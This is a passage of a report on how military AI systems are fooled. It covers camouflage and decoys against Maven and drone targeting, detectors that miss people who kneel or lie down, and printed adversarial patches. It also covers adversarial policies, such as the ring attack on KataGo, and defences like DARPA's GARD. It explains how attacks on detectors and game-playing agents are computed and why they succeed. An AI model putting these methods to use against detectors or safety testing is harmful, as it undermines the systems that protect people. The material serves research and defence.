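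Scharre watched a developer demonstrate this on a range. The pilot took his hands off the controls and the drone flew into the target. The simple software tracked a patch of pixels and kept the drone centred on them, without sophisticated machine learning.

Such a tracker does not have to recognize a tank, because the pilot has already done so. A burnt-out turret or a snowy field should therefore cause it much less trouble than they caused Maven. But it may fail if the patch changes shape as the drone gets closer, or disappears behind smoke or a tree. If the pilot locks on to a dummy tank, the software will steer the drone to the dummy. One hit on a range is not enough to estimate how often the tracker would hit moving targets whose crews are trying to survive.

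Software has a harder task when it must pick out the target itself. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in massive offensives, where nobody has time to hide the vehicles. That fits Maven's recovery in 2022, when its new training pictures included a column of tanks on an open road. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone maker Livingstone spoke to leave the final decision to strike to a human operator.

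Matviyuk's estimate is probably the most useful recent figure on deliberate countermeasures, but it is rough. "Capture" might mean recognising a target, locking on to it or hitting it. He did not say how many flights the estimate covers or how often human pilots find targets under the same camouflage. If the software finds 45% of those targets, it is nearly as good as pilots who find 55%, but far worse than pilots who find 90%. Livingstone writes that the Pentagon's Maven data "bears that out", which goes too far, because the 60% and 30% figures concern different software and bad weather, not hidden vehicles.

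Camouflage also doesn't prove that the enemy has adapted to the algorithm. Soldiers covered vehicles with nets and branches long before drones had recognition software, and they would still do it today to hide from pilots. Evidence of adaptation would be a new kind of camouflage that appeared after the software did and fooled it more than it fooled people. A drone company could check its own recordings for this by comparing the targets its pilots found each month with those its software found. If the software kept falling further behind the pilots in similar terrain, that would suggest the enemy was adapting.

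By 2023, one Ukrainian company had claimed combat use of weapons that find and attack targets with no human involvement after launch. Scharre noted a year later that nobody had independently verified the claim.

### Who or what was fooled

A guided drone may miss because the software lost its lock or chose the wrong object, because the pilot chose the wrong object, or because jamming cut the link before the lock. The drone's own video is the best evidence of the cause, but jamming can cut off the video, and the crash may destroy any recording on board. A commander who knows only that 40 of 100 drones hit something cannot tell how many of the other 60 missed because of recognition failures.

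Missed targets and decoys also make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an algorithm marks a plywood rocket launcher, an officer accepts the target and a missile destroys it. Unless someone inspects the wreckage, the log will list one launcher found and destroyed. If the algorithm missed a real launcher under a net nearby, the log will not include it.

An operator's approval does not show that he checked the algorithm's answer. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had marked each target. If he accepted a decoy, he and the algorithm were both wrong, and no one could tell from the strike record whether a slower look would have caught the mistake. *AI military targeting may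 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

In the worst recent case, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people on the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, in February 2026. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had selected the school as a target. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school, and former officials told Semafor that humans were to blame. In late March, Livingstone reported that Congress was still waiting for an official explanation. If these accounts are right, the strike probably did not involve image recognition, and even a perfect detector would not have prevented it unless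 someone had pointed it at the building. In that case, the strike is not evidence for or against the brittleness of Maven's algorithms.

### What gets published

Maven has been exempt from Freedom of Information requests for years, and its budget is classified, according to Kraus. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that its algorithms aided is also classified, Shabibi reports. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an enemy who learned that a detector fails on vehicles without turrets could build dummy vehicles with turrets and take the turrets off real ones.

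The figures officials publish are mostly on speed and scale. In a May 2025 keynote at an industry conference, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which was then running part of Maven, said that Maven had 20,000 active users and that its models' time lag had improved by 80% in a year (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He called telling combatants from non-combatants vital, then said the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. That is an odd measure for an agency whose errors can kill people, because a model can reach a wrong conclusion just as fast. On accuracy, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure to support this.

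Other recent numbers are similar. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, an Army officer told CBS News (2026) that a decision which might have taken two or three hours five years earlier had taken three minutes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an Air Force planning experiment, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. These are real gains if the answers are good, but the figures measure the speed of planning and decision-making, not whether the target is actually there.

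The reports can be graded by how much an outsider could check.

| Report | What is public about the method | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force program right about 25% of the time | Both viewing angles, and whether there was one missile or several | Number of images, scoring rule, earlier score | Fair |
| Maven 60%, analysts 84% | A human comparison and a separate figure for poor conditions | What counts as correct, the images, time allowed | Fair |
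| Maven 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | The two settings | Number of images, whether the models and tasks were identical | Poor |
| Ukrainian automatic targeting captures under half | The suspected cause, camouflage | Number of flights, meaning of "capture", pilots' own rate | Poor |
| Maven marks a man in the bushes | One live raid, and an overall error rate above half | The video, and false detections during the raid | Poor |

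None of these reports would earn a good grade, because none provides the images or a full description of the test. Their sources also had different motives. Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones but was admitting a limitation, which makes him more believable on that point. NGA was promoting its own programme.

The reports of failures in new terrain are more credible than any single percentage, because the failures recur in different systems and the people who reported them had little to gain. Performance probably did fall sharply between desert and jungle or snow. The Pentagon may know whether an enemy who studied Maven could deliberately cause an equally large drop, but it has good reason not to say. It could still publish a little more without helping that enemy, such as detection and false alarm rates that an independent agency measures every year on a fixed set of old images.

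## Laboratory experiments on fooling image recognition

The Marines at the traffic circle changed their posture, covered themselves and moved in strange ways, so nobody can tell which of these made the robot fail. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same, for example by showing a detector the same scene with a person standing and then kneeling. They also know how many people are in each picture, a number missing from the combat reports.

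### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

In a well-known experiment, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested image recognition on objects instead of people. They rendered computer models of 20 vehicles, such as buses and fire engines, and 10 street items, such as traffic lights, against a plain background. A standard image classifier named 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects were upright and at ordinary distances. When a program chose the rotation, position and distance at random, the classifier was right on only 3.09% of the views of a typical object. This result is the basis for the study's headline figure that such classifiers get 97% of poses wrong.

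The 97% overstates the effect of rotation, because the random views also placed objects far from the camera, where they looked small. A second test separated these effects by starting from views that the classifier had got right and changing one thing at a time. Tipping an object forwards or backwards by a random amount typically made the classifier fail 83% of the time, and turning it on the spot 69%. A person doing a somersault also tips forwards or backwards, but curls into a ball as well.

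The classifier tended to be less confident when it was wrong, which would be a useful warning to someone reading its answers. A people detector that gives a somersaulting man a low score reports nothing, so its user gets no such warning.

Alcorn and colleagues also retrained a classifier on random views of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven other objects of the same kinds. Similarly, a developer who films a few Marines somersaulting may mostly teach the detector to recognise those Marines. Thirty objects is a tiny training set, though, and a larger one would probably improve results more on new objects.

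In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and programs the same test. Each picture showed one of 51 kinds of object, and the viewer chose between two names for it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
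| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The networks' score of 67.1% on the rotated pictures is what a network would get by recognizing about a third of them and guessing on the others. But the researchers had picked nearly half of the pictures because another network had failed on them, which biases the test against networks. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80%, and people were still nearly always right.

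People took about two seconds per picture when they had no time limit, and a sentry usually has that long. This only partly supports Scharre's view that a human would have seen through the Marines' tricks, because a guard has to notice an intruder first, whereas these viewers saw one object in the middle of a screen and chose between two names.

The last three rows show vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. All three date from 2024 and have newer successors, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Gemini's result refutes the claim that AI in general can't recognise things in odd poses. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini did well because it reasoned about the pictures somewhat as people do or because it was trained on different data.

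A sentry robot could use such a model even if the model were slow. If a somersaulting Marine took five minutes to arrive, a model that examined one whole image every ten seconds could examine 30 images of him. But it would have to examine whole images, because if it only checked what an ordinary detector had already picked out, it would be no better than the human operator at Fort Knox at catching intruders the detector missed.

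### People who kneel, sit or lie down

Experiments on people are more relevant to the Marines' game than experiments on buses, because people can change posture. For *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) recorded people with a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The people were walking, standing, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. The recordings were used to develop detectors for rescue robots, which often have to find people on the ground.

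They then removed every person lying down from the training data and tested the detectors on people lying down. Every detector's score for these people fell to nearly zero. This is close to a controlled test of Scharre's explanation for the Marines' success, because the detectors failed on a posture missing from their training data.

The detectors had not been good at finding people lying down to begin with. The table gives the average precision of four of the detectors after training on every posture. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines missed people and false alarms over all thresholds.

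| Detector | Sensors | Walking | Standing | Sitting | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.5 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 23.8 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 62.6 | 32.3 | 45.0 | 22.3 |
| Tri-BEVFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 71.0 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 68.0 | 22.6 | 49.7 | 18.4 |

No detector in the study scored above 24 on people lying down, so the fall to nearly zero started from a low base. The detectors also scored badly on standing people, which posture can't easily explain. The number of training examples or people's distance from the sensors may also have mattered.

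The scoring was also stricter than a sentry needs. A detection counted only if the detector's three-dimensional box overlapped the true one by at least half. A detector trained on upright people might notice a man lying on the ground but draw an upright box around him. If both boxes measure 1.8 by 0.5 by 0.5 metres and are centred on the same spot on the ground, they overlap by only about 16%, and the man counts as missed. A sentry robot that made this mistake would still raise the alarm. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from badly shaped boxes. Counting how often the detectors reported anything near a lying person would show how much.

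The drop is smaller when a detector has had some chance to learn the posture. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula work for a company whose robots move among construction crews. For *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026), they rendered 200 construction scenes containing 968 people, first with everyone standing and then with the same figures in poses taken from real footage, including kneeling and bending. They tested YOLO11s, a small, fast detector that they had fine-tuned on 200 construction photographs. It found 54.6% of the standing figures, and its detection rate for the posed figures was about 17 percentage points lower.

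A crouching person also takes up less of the picture, so the researchers checked whether size alone explained the drop. They selected 130 people who were well clear of one another and the edges of the picture. In this group, the drop was 29 points at natural size and 18 points after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones. Smaller size therefore explains only part of the effect.

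They ran the same test on OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which searches an image for whatever its user names. Its detection rate fell by 14.7 points over all 968 people and by 10 points at matched height. In the group of 130, the result was too uncertain to rule out no drop. Broader training may help a little, but the 14.7-point fall suggests that an open-vocabulary detector can still have trouble with people who aren't upright.

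These images are renderings, and the detectors were sensitive to more than posture. Replacing the original human figures with new ones, all of them upright, raised YOLO11s's detection rate by about 17 points, as much as the new poses lowered it. The 17-point drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much posture would affect the detection of real soldiers.

A drop of that size is also too small to explain the Marines' result at the traffic circle. A detector that finds 37% of kneeling people in single images would miss someone in all ten of ten independent images only about 1% of the time (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). Real images are not independent, but a Marine who crossed 300 metres gave the robot far more than ten. The collapse that Kramer and colleagues found fits the Marines' result much better, which suggests that the missing training examples hurt detection more than the odd postures did.

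Collecting those examples is difficult because companies often sort their footage with software that discards people whose body positions it can't estimate reliably. Agarwal and colleagues checked such a filter in four ways and found that kneeling and deeply bent people passed it at between about a quarter and two-thirds of the rate for everyone else. They did not verify the discarded pictures by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a developer who films hundreds of crouching people could lose most of them before training begins, even though a picture can be good for training a detector to locate people when the position of an elbow is uncertain.

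### Hidden legs and cardboard boxes

Occlusion also impairs detection, and the effect depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors trained on street scenes. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, the miss rate rose by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together.

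Both findings are consistent with a detector that relies heavily on the outline of walking legs, which a man carrying a fir tree might well cover. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment's, because a parked car that hides a pedestrian's ankles usually hides much of the rest of the body too.

A closed box hides the whole person, so the robot would need either another sensor or software that treats a moving box as suspicious.

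Other sensors can also have trouble with crouching people. *RadPose* (2026) describes a system that estimates body positions from radio reflections. Most of its failures occurred when people sat or squatted, because reflections from different parts of the body merged. It also performed poorly near metal railings and wall corners. Two Marines squatting under a box would be a hard case for it. But a sentry only needs to detect that something the size of two men is coming closer, which is much easier than estimating the position of every limb.

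*HitoMi-Cam* (2025) detects people by how their clothing reflects light in four spectral bands, rather than by their shape. This could work well against a man somersaulting in uniform, since the movement does not change the material of his clothes. It would fail if he hid in the box, because the box would block any camera's view of his clothing.

A good re-creation of the Marines' box test would need an empty box as a control. The testers could pull the empty box along the road on a string, then have two people move along the road under it, and then have the same people walk the route uncovered. If the robot raised the alarm for the box both with and without people, it would be detecting moving boxes, which is good enough for a sentry on an empty road but would cause false alarms beside a warehouse, where boxes often move. If it raised the alarm only when the box was occupied, some sensor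 would be detecting the people inside.

### Patterns computed to fool a detector

Most laboratory work on deceiving image recognition concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker finds one by doing roughly the opposite of training: he leaves the network's parameters alone and adjusts the picture to increase its errors. If s(x) is the score that a detector gives for "person" in picture x, and A is the set of pictures the attacker is able to bring about, the aim is to find

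x* = the x in A for which s(x) is smallest

A computer does this in small steps, each time making the change that lowers the score most.

The experiments differ mainly in which changes the attacker can make. Early work allowed faint changes to every pixel, which a real attacker could make only by breaking into the system that carries the images. A printed patch can show anything that fits on the paper. Alcorn's experiment varied the position and rotation of a bus. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places that experiment on the boundary between an attack and ordinary distribution shift, presumably because a bus can also end up on its side by accident. The eight Marines could do anything they liked with whatever was lying around, and they guessed at what would work.

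Guessing works much better for poses than for patterns. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé computed a colourful square, about 40 centimetres across when printed, to hide people from a popular detector called YOLOv2. They pasted it digitally onto people in a standard set of photographs. The detector found 26% of the people behind the best pattern and 87% of those behind a square of random noise. A random pattern therefore achieved little, whereas a random view of a bus defeated Alcorn's classifier nearly every time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the gap is large. Somebody with no access to the software can expect to find a pose that works by trying a few, but not a pattern.

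The random-noise control also separates the effect of covering part of the body from the effect of the computed pattern. The detection rate without a patch was 100% because the researchers counted only people the detector had found in the original photographs. A patch of random noise lowered the rate by about 13 points, and the computed pattern lowered it by about another 61.

Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. It seemed to work quite well, but they gave no detection rate. The patch had to be in the right place on the body, and the digital patches did not work well against a detector with a completely different design. They had varied the patch's size, angle and brightness while computing it to make it more robust, but did not report how it performed under each condition.

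Patches can be very effective in digital tests. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that can make a detector miss every object in an image, wherever the patch is placed. It reduced a YOLO detector's average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%. Patches tend to be less effective in physical tests. In the 2026 study of disguised drone boats, for example, the printed patches usually failed to hide the hull.

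### Distance, posture and a second sensor

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, flew a drone over a Jeep to test how well patches work at a distance. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, assumed the attacker had every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detectors they used. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they interfered with detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not make out the pattern from higher up. Even at 100 feet, the detectors mistook the Jeep for two separate objects instead of missing it.

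The Jeep experiment is better evidence of how distance affects the patches than of how often they work, because two of the three detectors were not designed for desert and none had a category for Jeeps.

Distance would also hinder someone approaching a sentry on the ground, though less. With the camera assumed earlier for the traffic circle, a man standing 100 metres away is about 30 pixels tall, which may be enough to detect him, but a 40-centimetre patch on his chest is only about seven pixels wide. At 30 metres, the patch is about 22 pixels wide and might begin to work. Until then it is too small to protect him, whereas a cardboard box hides him at any distance.

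Some postures also weaken patches. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested patterns that volunteers wore to fool detectors working from heat images. The patterns worked better on standing people than on sitting ones. Crossing the arms cut the success rate by 20 to 21%, while lifting or spreading them cut it by at most 8%. The researchers had computed the patterns on a model of a standing body with its arms hanging down, so attackers can suffer from distribution shift too. Keeping the arms down to preserve the effect would hinder a soldier crossing open ground.

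That experiment also shows that switching from an ordinary camera to a thermal one does not remove the risk. Using both would make an attack harder, since one disguise would have to fool two kinds of sensor. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors for this reason and point out that a printed patch over a target would not fool radar.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Adding a second sensor helps only if the software keeps tracking an object it can't yet identify.

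### Whether the doubt covers simple concealment

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs a lot of information, cannot choose the camera's angle or distance, and might need a patch the size of a football field to hide something from a high-flying aircraft.

One of the supporting arguments is weak because it treats nearly identical video frames as independent chances to detect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the detector would identify a moving vehicle in one frame in 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. The argument is stronger over several minutes, as the aircraft moves and its camera films the patch from new angles.

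Secrecy gives a detector limited protection. In another of RAND's experiments, on small digital pictures, an attacker who knew everything about a classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. An attacker's main obstacle is therefore getting a pattern to work in the field, not a lack of inside knowledge.

DARPA similarly states on its page for *SABER*, a programme that will attack military AI systems to test them, that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that the Pentagon has only a limited ability to check its deployed systems for these weaknesses, and that the risks remain largely unknown. If hardly anyone has checked for these weaknesses, the lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that the systems are safe.

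Other institutions sound more worried. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls attacks on the availability, integrity and confidentiality of AI systems highly consequential, and considers strong cyber defence the first protection against many, probably most, of them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that academic attacks may fail in real situations, but it draws partly on RAND's study, so it is not independent support. The 2025 paper also argues that an attacker who can break into the computers will often find that easier than computing a pattern.

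Much of this disagreement arises because the institutions are answering different questions. An unlikely attack can still do great harm, and a patch that fails against an aircraft's camera may fool one at a gate. RAND is probably right about printed patterns against airborne cameras, since it is the only one of these institutions to support its view with a flight test.

These doubts do not apply to the cardboard box. Zhang and colleagues define adversarial attacks as AI-based techniques for fooling classifiers, and their objections concern computing a pattern and making it readable to a distant camera, neither of which a man under a box has to do. They also argue that attackers often have cheaper, more practical and more effective methods that involve no AI, which implies that armies should worry more about simple concealment than about patches.

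Their experiments with sound largely show the same thing. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings. An elaborate computed disturbance reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a crude reduction in the sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is unfair to the computed disturbance, which was designed to defeat transcription, not speaker identification. Still, reducing the sampling rate cut accuracy by more than half, and people couldn't hear the change when the rate fell by 10%.

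Defenders can often spot simple tricks and retrain their detectors to counter them. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues placed small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and the detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, its precision recovered to 56%. A detector could probably also learn to recognize people hiding under cardboard boxes, but the enemy could then switch to a different cover.

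### What GARD produced

DARPA's main programme on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). When the programme started, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack, which are much harder to build but much more useful against an adversary who adapts.

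The clearest results are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a test platform on which researchers can run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario. Armory uses a software library for attacking and defending models. The library existed before GARD, and the programme's researchers worked to improve it. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, they also published a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors in the real world, and a collection of deliberately simple defences for newcomers to practise on.

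In its budget documents, DARPA blamed the brittleness of earlier defences partly on weak testing. A shared testing platform makes it harder for a developer to claim success after trying only an easy attack. But a platform that runs known attacks can't measure how well a defence copes with an attack nobody has thought of yet.

It is less clear how well the defences work. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against patches and noise in the data. Turek gave no figures, and even the best available defence can still fail often. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use, and GARD was due to wind down that year.

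GARD's published aims concern computed attacks, such as Turek's example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. A defence that removes the sticker's effect lets the detector recognise the tank. It would not help with a tank under a tarpaulin or two Marines under a box, because the camera captures no image of them for the defence to restore.

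## Experiments with opponents who search for a playing system's weaknesses

A detector can fail on a single picture, but a game-playing program makes one decision after another as its opponent responds, so one strange input may do it little harm. Games are a good way to test whether such programs have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. Researchers can play thousands of matches against the same copy of a program and record every move, whereas the Marines had one day of free play and AlphaDogfight's pilot had five fights.

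### Training an opponent only to win

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that makes an opposing AI player fail. Researchers find one by search or training. They first freeze the program they want to attack, called the victim, so that it stops learning. They then train a new program by reinforcement learning, with the victim as its only opponent and a reward only for winning. Because the victim's play no longer changes, it is a fixed part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary training methods work. Finally, the researchers inspect the games to see whether the attacker has become a better player or has found a mistake peculiar to this victim.

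In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers to find weaknesses in simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. Each attacker trained for less than 3% as long as its victim, and its training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the running game, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

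To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value, so the runner could no longer see the blocker. The ordinary blocker's win rate then rose from 47% to 78%. But the blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, which shows that the adversarial blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw.

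A blocker lying on the floor is an out-of-distribution input, but its strangeness does not fully explain why it wins. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, even though random opponents disturbed the victims' internal activity nearly as much as the adversarial ones did. The adversarial blockers had learned particular positions that mattered. In the image recognition experiments, by contrast, random poses were usually enough to fool a classifier. Random and limp opponents also won up to half the time in the penalty game, so some victims did fail against opponents that were merely strange.

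The attack did not always work. A wrestler loses if it falls over, so the adversarial wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of their bouts, but the kneeling wrestler did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. Attacks on four-legged wrestlers mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim receives fewer numbers describing a four-legged opponent's joints, which gives the attacker less to manipulate. A four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the failures.

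The researchers then retrained the runner against its attacker, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this attacker lost its ability to beat ordinary blockers, and one trained against both still got somewhat worse at beating them. Retraining also seems to have left another weakness, because new attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to real blocking.

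### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not very good at their sports, which may explain their failures. Go is a better test because the best programs play far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, a free Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and examines many possible continuations before each move.

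In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed version of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. An untrained attacker would have lost every game and learned little, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions and moved it to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

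The first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker, partly because of stray stones that human players would normally agree to remove. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

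The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched version, and it found a more interesting mistake. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network evaluates such groups badly. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The estimate therefore gives no useful warning, as with the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

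Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough. These results are for the version without the rule against early passing:

| Search steps per KataGo move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million steps, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

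The attacker plays Go badly. According to *Human games*, the research team's published record of matches, a novice on the team beat it in both of their games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A rating system ranks players in a single order of strength, which cannot describe these results. KataGo's rating against ordinary opponents therefore did not reveal this weakness.

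Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Most of those people presumably wanted to learn from KataGo rather than look for its weaknesses.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring trick himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program then available on a public Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program still had enough points to win. If the games were independent, his true win rate was above about 72%, with 95% confidence. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

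Pelrine's wins show that a person can learn the trick from a machine and use it against other programs, though not that a person could have discovered it alone. The attacking program had never practised against Leela Zero, another Go program, and won only 6.1% of games against it, while Pelrine won six of nine. The search settings may have differed, but the gap is large. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust it when the opponent replied differently. A soldier who learned why a sentry robot fails could probably adapt that knowledge to a different robot.

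### Three repairs, and three new defeats

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only a little search. But Wang and colleagues gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network when the network used 4,096 search steps.

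In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after more training and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated attack and repair for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's practice games in each round played against the latest attacker. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual kind evaluates groups of stones too locally, which would explain why KataGo misreads a long ring.

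| Defence | Earlier attackers' win rate | Newly trained attackers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 91% at 512 search steps, and 56% at 65,536 against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Low single digits | 81% at 512 steps, and 42% at 65,536 for a different attacker |
| A different kind of network | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

One new attacker, which did not use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from taking back a stone it needed. Most of the others still used rings, but with different shapes or different stones inside. People barely notice these differences and defend against all the variants in much the same way. KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training positions, but not how to defend against rings in general. If the sentry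 detector in the earlier example had learned this narrowly, the enemy could have beaten it with a different blanket instead of having to switch to plywood.

Because the transformer also failed, the usual network design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that practises against an equally strong copy of itself gains little by exploring such odd positions. This is plausible, but they did not test any other training method. They list some that might be more robust, such as practising against a varied population of opponents. Falco, which won AlphaDogfight, trained that way, but nobody has published an attempt to train an attacker to beat it.

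The repairs had some effect. The attacker that beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. An opponent with limited time might well give up on such a system. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. An army that already knows the enemy's trick can therefore expect to fix the weakness fairly easily, but most of its effort will go into finding the next trick before the enemy does.

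### What work in 2025 and 2026 adds

Newer studies mostly concern other games and testing methods. None of the four described here reports a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

The September 2026 study *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* covers the battle phase of a card game called Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. This is a milder version of the Go result, since a buyer who compared the programs only in head-to-head matches would have thought them equally safe. However, the study trained an opponent only once against each program, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

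*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how easily a test can make a defence look stronger than it is. It compares six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. These attackers tamper with what the program observes, rather than playing as its opponent. The strongest 5% of attackers differ greatly from one defence to another. Each defence therefore needs its own search for attacks, and a developer who reuses the attack settings that worked on last year's system will probably overrate this year's.

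Finding a playing system's weaknesses may be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations in which a program plays badly and doesn't require training an attacker first. It is faster than the approach Wang and colleagues used, and it works with any program design.

An attacker with no interest in its own survival can also produce useless results. In a coin-collecting game where both players could do well, an ordinary attacker made every victim score zero by collecting nothing itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rules out this self-sabotage, and programs trained against the remaining attackers were more robust. A military red team should likewise count the casualties that each tactic would cause.

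### Gaps that people found on their own

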